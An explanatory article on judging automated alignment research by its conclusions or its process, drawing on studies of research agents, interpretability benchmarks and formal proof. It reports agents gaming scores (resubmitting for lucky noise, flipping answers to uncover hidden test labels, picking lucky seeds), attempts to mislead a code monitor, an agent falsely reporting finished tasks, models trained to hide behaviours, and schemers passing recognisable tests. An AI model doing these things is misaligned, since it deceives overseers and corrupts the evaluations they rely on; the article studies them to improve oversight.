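# Should automated alignment research be judged by its conclusions or by its investigative process?

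## What does it mean to judge research by its conclusions or by its process?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it deals with specific failures, such as a language model agreeing with a user it should correct (sycophancy), making claims its sources do not support, or complying with a harmful request because it is framed as role-play. Researchers look for these tendencies, try to find their causes, and test ways of training them out.

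In automated alignment research, AI models called research agents now do part of the work. They plan experiments, run them with software tools, interpret the results and decide what to do next. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. The agents in that study proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. People still have to decide which results to believe. They can look at how well the answer scores or at the work that produced it.

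*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system better aligned. Current agents are best suited to empirical research. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, and often as the hardest part, so an agent may be very good at raising a score while the choice of score still depends on somebody's judgement.

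### A run, from question to finding

A run is one attempt by a research agent at one task, from instructions to final answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for agents to investigate. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to disclose that behaviour when asked. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

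The agent has to find out what behaviour is hidden in the model. It can chat with the model, and it keeps a log of observations and a list of candidate behaviours. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it must narrow its findings to ten predictions. Chat alone rarely uncovers the favouritism, because the model acts normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic. In some runs the agent also had a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. The model then produced messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". When the agent sent similar messages back as if a user had typed them, it got gushing praise. When it posed as users from other AI labs, it got ordinary replies. With this tool, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and in 14 of 16 on another.

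Most of the vocabulary for the rest of the subject can hang on this example. The **conclusion** is the finding or method that a run reports at the end, here a list of predictions with the favouritism on it. The **investigative process** is what the agent did to reach its conclusion: the hypotheses it raised, the tests it ran, the evidence it used and the beliefs it revised. The **trajectory** is the record of the run, meaning the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, in order. (The process and its record are different things, since a record can be incomplete or misleading.)

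An **answer score** grades only the conclusion, by comparing it with a reference answer or a benchmark. In the score Sheshadri and colleagues used, a language model reads the ten predictions and decides whether any of them matches the behaviour the researchers planted. A **process audit** inspects the trajectory, code and logs as well as the conclusion. An auditor of the favouritism run would check whether the agent tried users from other labs. Without that comparison, the praise could equally come from a model that flatters everyone, which is another of the 14 behaviours.

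In other runs the conclusion is a method. Each agent in the study by Chen and colleagues reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then picks a promising way to reduce one failure, such as deception. It writes up the method as a short paper, trains a small model for about half an hour, and sends the result to a separate evaluator. The answer score is based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect benchmark result the method closes. This set-up already includes some checks on process. The agent must finish the paper before it sees any result, so that it cannot invent a rationale afterwards, and a second AI model checks that the code does what the paper describes.

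Evaluators can also score the process itself. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for information and write reports, grades the research process separately from the finished text. One check is whether the report's key findings match those that came up during the research.

### Two meanings of "process"

The word "process" causes confusion because people use it for two different things. One is the sequence of steps in a single run. The other is the kind of system that did the work, including how its developers trained it, what motivates it (if anything does), and how often it has been right before.

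The second meaning appears in a widely used distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research. Suppose a process produces an output, and you want to know whether the output has some property. In Carlsmith's example, the output is a string theory textbook by a group of professors, and the property is broad accuracy. Evaluation is output-focused to the extent that you examine the book, and process-focused to the extent that you examine whatever produced it. For automated research, the process is the AI and the way its developers made it.

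On this account, process-focused evaluation means judging whether an agent's good behaviour in areas where people can check its work well will generalise to areas where they can't. They can study how the agent behaves across many situations, or look inside the model for signs of what it is doing. Carlsmith points out that scientists rely on similar judgements about each other. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has decent grounds for thinking the colleague was trying to get it right, and such grounds are harder to find with an AI. Most real evaluation mixes the two approaches, and in Carlsmith's view knowledge of the producer matters more as direct checks on the product get weaker. The difficulty is greatest for conceptual research, where there may be no experiment to settle a question and people can only think and argue.

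Knowing how a system works does not show what happened in a particular run. One of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when a user raises specific legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can name, and ran it 16 times against the same model. The agent found the behaviour in eight runs, although its training, its tools and the target were identical each time. Someone who knew everything about the system would therefore still need the answer key or the run's trajectory to do better than chance at deciding whether to believe its report.

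Conversely, a clean-looking trajectory deserves less trust when the agent has a record of misreporting its own work. In what follows, "process" on its own means the steps of one run, not the agent's training or track record.

### A finding, an agent, or a case for safety

The choice also depends on what is being judged. Suppose an agent reports that a model favours Anthropic researchers. A developer about to release that model needs to know whether this one claim is true. If the developer had planted the behaviour, the answer score would show whether the agent was right. But a newly trained model has no answer key, and alignment results are often hard to check directly, so the developer will probably want to see which comparisons the agent made, or to repeat them.

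Answer scores work much better for choosing between two agents, because luck tends to even out over many tasks with known answers. This is why Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of tools and target 16 times. How to summarise such runs depends on how the agent will be used. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts but has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. That gap matters a great deal if people will rely on every report, but little if one good result is enough.

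Averaging doesn't correct for a shortcut that works every time, though. An agent that had memorised the list of 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* could name the same ten in every run without sending the target a single message. Each behaviour belongs to four of the 56 models, so the agent would be right about 40 of them, or 71%. The best set of tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested reached 58%. Anyone who glanced at the trajectories would see the shortcut, so even a comparison of agents requires reading some runs alongside the scores.

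The third thing that may be judged is a whole body of findings, which a developer combines to decide whether a model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an overall safety assessment. Here, that means an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing an objective of its own). Individual findings can be wrong, but the assessment can also be badly wrong when every finding is correct up to its stated uncertainty, because whoever combined them misjudged how far they depend on one another.

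One example is a set of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming but all rely on the same unexamined assumption about how such models work. As a hypothetical, each paper might have a one-in-five chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. If the shared assumption is the only thing that can go wrong, that chance is one in five.

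We have some reason to expect this sort of dependence from research agents, since they may share the same underlying model and read the same material. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed to reduce sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those to reduce power-seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. Similar methods need not share a false assumption, and the agents did switch approach on some failures when another worked better. Still, ten such results are weaker evidence than ten from groups that had never read each other's work. Scoring each paper's answer or auditing each run separately might not reveal the problem, so someone has to compare the runs to see what they have in common.

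So a person could reasonably rank agents mostly by their answer scores, insist on an audit before acting on a single surprising finding, and want more than scores and audits before declaring a model safe.

### Two simple positions

The plainest case for judging research only by its conclusions is that a finding is right or wrong however it was reached. A training method that makes a model more honest works even for people who don't know how an agent found it. The best practical reason for this view is that evaluators are not very good at predicting which approaches will work. In their guide, Anthropic's engineers warn against checking that an agent followed a set sequence of steps, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of. They write that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*,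 Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. They call the problem outcome-gradable because success can be measured by a score on test questions whose answers the agents never see. The agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, and preliminary experiments suggested that a prescribed workflow often made them perform worse. A reviewer who judged those runs by how promising the plans looked would have rejected good methods.

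The opposing view is that an unsupported right answer is luck. People usually want to apply a finding beyond the case already checked, to the next model or dataset, and the evidence behind the finding justifies doing so. A correct guess comes with no such evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the same weak-teacher project, describes an agent that noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to choose that answer and skipped the teacher altogether. Many of the answers would have been right, but they taught nobody anything about learning from a weak teacher, so the researchers disqualified the entry. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, warning that an agent which explains a model's inner circuits may match the published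 explanation from memory or by informed guessing. When Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor review their 1,601 trajectories, it flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had mostly just resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise in the scoring would produce a higher number. Any higher number was a real output of the evaluator, but one would have to know about the earlier tries to see how little it meant.

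Few people who work with agents think research should be judged only by its conclusions or only by its process. The Anthropic engineers who recommend grading what an agent produces also won't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

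## What happened when an interpretability agent was graded on its conclusions?

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues reported the results of grading a research agent on its answers alone. The agent worked on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of alignment research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what its internal parts do. Its answers were close enough to those of human experts to look competitive, but a much simpler system that couldn't run experiments scored about the same. Haklay and colleagues investigated why, and much of their paper describes the problems they found with the score.

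### Explaining the parts of a circuit

Language models process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between words, and a component called an MLP, which works on each word separately. A circuit is the small set of these components that produces a particular behaviour. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) checked proposed circuits by giving the model a normal sentence but replacing the activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered sentence. If the model still gives its normal answer, the circuit accounts for the behaviour.

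The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts the last word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary, the indirect object, and on sentences like this the model assigns the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads that together carry out three steps: find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect that John has appeared before, others stop later heads from attending to John, and a few "name mover" heads copy Mary to the end of the sentence.

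Haklay and colleagues told their agent which components belonged to a circuit and asked what each one contributed. The agent had three main tools. One shows which words an attention head attends to, and another shows which next word the head's output makes more likely. The third, patching, replaces a head's activity with activity from a different sentence so the agent can see whether the model's prediction changes.

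One of their example runs concerns head 9 in layer 9, which Wang and colleagues had labelled a name mover. The agent started with initial results showing that, at the final "to", the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving, and its output strongly favoured that person's name. The agent then wrote down five hypotheses: the head might pick out the recipient of a gift, pick out whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb, favour the first person mentioned, look at a fixed position in the sentence, or combine the meaning of the verb with the grammar of "to".

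These hypotheses predict different things, so the agent chose experiments to separate them. It tried sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. It stated a purpose for each experiment, revised its hypotheses based on the results, and repeated the process. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, works only for human names, and raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.08 to 0.16. It added that such a head makes "evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

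### The tie

The full evaluation covered six published circuit analyses. Two dealt with the indirect-object task in different models, and the other four dealt with comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging about 14 calls over 4.5 iterations for each component.

A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanation of each component matched the published one. Another measure compared the system's grouping of components by function with the grouping in the original papers. Both measures score the agent's answers against published papers. Researchers also use grading by replication in other fields. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents have to reproduce the main results of astrophysics papers. This method is appealing because experts have already investigated each component,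 so nobody has to repeat that work to mark the agent's answer.

The simpler system, a one-shot baseline, ran on Claude Opus 4.1, as the agent did. It received experimental results and had to explain the component in a single attempt. It couldn't try a new sentence, test a rival explanation or revise its answer. It did about as well as the agent when graded against the published answer keys.

### Doubtful answer keys

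The published explanations are themselves findings, and some are questionable. Tigges and colleagues labelled one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked the label on 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

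Such a label can arise because the previous-token score that Tigges and colleagues used is an average of how much attention a head pays to the preceding token. A head can have a high average compared with other heads and still spend most of its attention elsewhere on many texts. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that thresholds for scores like these "can be arbitrary". They wanted to apply the same labels consistently while a model was training. Thresholds are reasonable for that, but using the resulting labels as the correct answers when grading an agent is more demanding.

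The box-tracking task has the same problem on a larger scale. The original paper grouped 40 heads together as supposedly fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. One head attended most to the correct object 90% of the time, and another did so only 2% of the time. For a third head, the output favoured an incorrect object in 66% of cases. The group label may be a fair summary, but it's a poor standard for grading conclusions about individual heads. Even the indirect-object circuit, probably the most thoroughly studied of the six, is not fully explained. Wang and colleagues wrote that their explanation failed the hardest of their own tests.

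### A score that ignores the investigation

Better answer keys would not fix the second pitfall, which is that an answer score treats two researchers alike when they reach the same conclusion by very different routes. The agent tests its hypotheses on new sentences, which Haklay and colleagues regard as a key advantage over the one-shot baseline, but the grading did not reward this testing.

Agents can get the same score after very different investigations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) later compared two agents on 31 circuits. One had to follow a fixed cycle of observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it, while the other, Claude Code, could work however it liked. Both correctly described the circuit's overall task 76.7% of the time, but Claude Code changed something inside the model to test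 its explanation in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. The fixed-cycle agent scored higher on the roles of individual components, so a more detailed answer score picked up part of the difference, but the four guesses were visible only in the trajectories.

### Memorised findings

The third pitfall is that the agent may already know the answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the indirect-object circuit without running experiments or searching the web. It named the paper and listed the heads by number. Its lists of name movers, heads that suppress the repeated name, previous-token heads and induction heads (which recognise repeated patterns) match the published ones exactly. For the heads that detect duplicates, it gave the three correct ones and two extras. GPT-5,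 the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately, and credited the work to Anthropic when the authors were at Redwood Research.

Haklay and colleagues found this only because they asked directly. Reading the trajectories would probably not have exposed it. Claude never said during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology, although the one-shot system called head 9 in layer 9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, even though the model behind both effectively knew them. So imperfect answers in fresh wording don't rule out memory.

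Informed guessing is harder still to rule out. In repeated attempts, Claude said it didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but then outlined how such a circuit would have to work (link each object to its box, find the box in the question, retrieve the object). Its outline broadly agreed with the published account. Researchers have studied only a few simple behaviours this closely, and a model has only a few sensible ways to perform them.

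Khan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using 84 small models whose circuits were known by design, so the answer key came from the program each model was meant to implement. They left out the two available indirect-object circuits because agents might have memorised the answers. For a further test on an ordinary language model, they chose a circuit from a paper published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models they used.

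### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues also tried to find out how far the systems relied on memory, by corrupting the experimental results (one way of editing the evidence to see whether the answer follows). They shuffled each result, for example by reassigning the probabilities to different words, and then mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

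The system receives the real result at α = 0 and only the shuffled one at α = 1. Both systems ran on the indirect-object task three times at each of seven noise levels, and both got much worse once α rose above 0.7. A system that only recited what it remembered should have done equally well at every level, so memory alone can't explain their scores.

Below that level the noise made little difference, and it's hard to know why. The systems may have fallen back on memory, or they may have found the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head's output gives Mary a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves that 0.9 to an unrelated word. At α = 0.7 the unrelated word gets 0.63, but Mary still gets 0.27. Someone looking at several such sentences could notice that the right name keeps appearing while the unrelated word changes.

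Memory could also explain the drop at high noise. The model may need clean results to recognise a name mover and recall its description. Scrambling them would then lower the score even if the model hadn't reasoned from them. And since the two systems got worse in much the same way, the experiment doesn't help explain why they tied.

### Swapping components instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that uses only the model, as an alternative to published answer keys. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes, and measured how much the model's predictions changed after each swap. They defined the distance between the heads as the average of the two changes.

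They then asked whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. The standard measure for this, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated groups. They reported average scores for five of the six tasks:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
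| Indirect object (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groupings scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the measure has some validity. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the published ones. Scores varied a lot between runs, and each system's best run on the acronym task reached 0.30, well above the published grouping.

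The agent has the higher average on two tasks and the one-shot baseline on three, mostly by small margins. The two are therefore still roughly tied when graded without the published answers, so bad answer keys probably don't fully explain the tie.

This measure also has limits. It covers only attention heads and grades only how they are grouped, so a system could group the heads correctly, describe them wrongly and still score well. It still doesn't assess how the agent reached its answer, so a memorised grouping would score as well as a discovered one. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

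### Two ways to read the tie

The agent's extra work may have been valuable in ways the score didn't measure. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar tie when they built an agent to explain the features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a model. They scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict which texts activate the feature. The agent, which could test its hypotheses, averaged 81.6% on 27 features, against 83.8% for a one-shot method. Human experts with a full set of tools got 67.6%. For one feature, the one-shot method's answer was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on one part of the test. An expert's answer, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were better, but that the scoring model couldn't handle the qualifications in them. That is plausible, although the experts wrote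 their explanations to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria.

Alternatively, the extra work may have added nothing here. In one run from the same project, the agent reworded an explanation 45 times, trying to raise the score by 2%, without investigating further. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, found that agents can design comparisons that rule out false candidates but often misread the measurements. An agent that misreads its results won't gain much from having more of them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked agents to predict how a model's behaviour would change after an edit to its prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes getting clear gains from such tools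 as an open challenge, citing work by Karvonen and colleagues.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that a refined explanation beat the one-shot version for between 64% and 83% of features, depending on which model wrote the explanations. But the agent had guided its revisions with the same measures used to compare the explanations, and up to four refined versions competed against a single original. If four refined versions and the original were ranked at random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time.

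The ablation by Khan and colleagues is more convincing, because their answer key didn't depend on earlier human interpretations. When they removed the testing stage from their agent, its accuracy at describing the circuit's task fell by 14 percentage points with one underlying model and by 10 with another. With the other two it fell by three points and one point, a difference of only a few circuits out of 84. Testing can clearly help, but how much it helps seems to depend on the model.

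None of this settles what happened in the study by Haklay and colleagues, where the same memorised papers may have raised both systems' scores and every comparison between them graded only the final answers. Deciding between the two readings would require testing the claims that came from the agent's extra experiments. The agent reported, for example, that head 9 in layer 9 does not respond to companies. Someone could test that claim, and the limits it reported for other heads, on a new set of sentences. If most of the claims held up, the agent had learned something that the score missed, but if most failed, it had gained very little from its 6,382 tool calls.

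## When can an alignment conclusion be checked without looking at how it was reached?

In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the experts behind the answer keys might have been wrong, and the agent might have memorised what they wrote. Neither problem affects a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. If every step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, whether the prover reasoned carefully, got lucky or copied the argument from someone else. Formal proof is therefore the strongest case for judging research by its conclusions. Most alignment findings aren't theorems, but some can be checked in a similar way using a measurement. Two studies from Anthropic in 2026 relied on such measurements.

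### Proofs that a computer can check

To have a computer check a proof, mathematicians rewrite it as code in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step obeys the rules of logic. People can also export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026). A reader therefore has to trust a short piece of code instead of the author. This matters because no mathematician can personally verify every result, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains.

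On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The company also shared Lean versions of proofs from the release. A result that comes with Lean code can be checked without knowing how the model found the argument or how long it took.

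OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean's kernel rejects a proof that contains this kind of mistake. Without proof code, an expert has to work through the argument to find the mistake.

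Even after a proof has been checked, someone has to read the formal statement and make sure it expresses the intended theorem, since the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong one. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right that believing Lean takes some trust, but trust in a small program that anyone can inspect is much easier to justify than trust in a company or its model.

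Other mathematicians object that they wanted more from the problem than a correct answer. In September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's release, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years turning it into ideas that students could learn. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can digest them, a solution becomes a less reliable sign of insight.

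In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks groups of mathematicians could learn to interpret AI proofs too.

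This dispute is about what a proof is for, and the kernel can't settle it. Similarly, in alignment, a developer who needs one model to stop flattering users may be satisfied with any training method that works. To know whether the method will work on a much more capable model, the developer also needs some idea of why it works.

### The weak-teacher experiment

Alignment researchers' closest equivalent to a proof checker is an automatic score on questions whose answers the agent never sees. Wen and colleagues chose to study learning from a weak teacher because it can be scored this way. Their teacher model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their student model had four billion. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for future AI systems more capable than their human supervisors.

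The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student taught by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the test questions. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80%. If a student trained by the weak teacher gets 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

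Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took the researchers far less time than coming up with them would have. The main practical attraction of judging by conclusions is that people can check much more work than they could do themselves.

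A high score on chat data doesn't show that a method will work elsewhere, so the researchers tried two of the best methods on maths and coding tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic, the top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's own initial guesses, which were much poorer on code.

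The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, but it produced only a half-point improvement, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the top-scoring method would have done. They suspect they measured Sonnet's preferences too crudely for the method to work.

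The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On coding tasks, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw which ones worked. They also trained models with many random seeds (settings that determine chance variation in training), kept the one that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next generation.

One trick used the score to uncover correct answers, even though they were kept on a separate server. Every test question had two possible answers, so an agent could switch its answer to one question, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

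None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The actual experiment had no limit, so the agents could use the test questions to choose their methods. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, as the best of many scores usually is.

Changing the source or difficulty of the test questions did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. On maths and coding, methods that exploited quirks of the data still did well on the changed questions. The researchers disqualified such entries because of how they worked. Anthropic concludes that automated research needs evaluations that agents can't tamper with, and that humans need to inspect both the results and the methods.

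### Ten failures and a stricter evaluation

In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues made the score much harder to game. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours working in parallel to improve a small model on three to five benchmarks at once.

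The score combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore had to reduce the failure on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Anthropic reported in its summary that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap under these rules, depending on the failure.

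The researchers then ran checks that the agents had not been able to practise on. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains also held when the researchers applied a leading method for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

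For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic's headline comparison overstates the agents' advantage over human researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the agents made roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison.

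Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the work and read every method before it ran, so these results did not come from judging conclusions alone. The monitor rejected code that used benchmark data, copied behaviour from the agent or another frontier model, or had a larger model generate the training data. The evaluator would not score a method without the monitor's approval.

A better final test could not have replaced the monitor. Suppose an agent had trained the small model to imitate Claude. The small model might have become more honest and rightly passed both the held-out benchmark and the Petri audits. But this method would not help align a model more capable than any available teacher, and only someone who looked at the training data would know that the agent had used it.

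Some agents tried to get around the monitor. Of the 39 runs that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, ten used training data that imitated a benchmark's format and eight included attempts to mislead the reviewer. None of these methods reached the top three on the leaderboard.

A smaller trial was closer to what developers eventually want from automated alignment research. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri result, and Petri was also used to measure its success. A good Petri result was stronger evidence in the main experiments, where nobody had used Petri to choose a method.

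### The argument from the UK AI Security Institute

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that many of the most important safety questions can't be scored like this. They expect the agents' research to contain serious errors that nobody notices, even assuming the agents are not deliberately sabotaging it.

Their argument starts with measurement. Developers can't give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty benchmarks, tests on weaker models, or signals from a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how well the proxy results apply to the real system.

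Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgement a fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear criterion for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, it's hard to write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people agree on the answer. It's hard to supervise judgements about whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a much more capable one, because human judgement may be systematically wrong. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

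Other sciences have the same problem but can usually recover from it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led the field to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get to correct their mistakes in time, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

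Agents seem to become less reliable as tasks get harder to complete or to score. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August results, worked on open problems from the same starting point as two human teams. The agent did substantial engineering and wrote two papers, but neither paper made real progress and experts rejected both. In another study from the survey, an automated review accepted ten of 37 manuscripts by autonomous systems, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. Two papers are a very small sample, but the contrast with the August results is what Bowkis and colleagues would predict.

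### Errors that agents share

The last part of the argument is about combining results, as in the earlier example of ten papers that relied on one assumption. Agents can share weights and training data as well as assumptions, and their reviewers can share biases. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the file name could recognise the test and behave well. Every copy of the agent might make this mistake, though a human researcher is unlikely to.

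Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Agents put it through a series of tests. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. Someone who assumes the tests are independent will halve the odds of scheming after every pass.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw, such as the revealing file name, which lets a scheming model pass every time. The chance that a scheming model passes *n* tests is then 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1 instead of 0.5ⁿ. The extra 0.1 makes little difference at first but a great deal later:

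| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming, with a 10% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After ten tests, someone who assumes the tests are independent would put the chance of scheming at about one in 4,000, when it is actually about one in 40. Running ten more tests would hardly help, because they would have the same flaw. Checking that each report is accurate wouldn't help either, because the model did pass every test.

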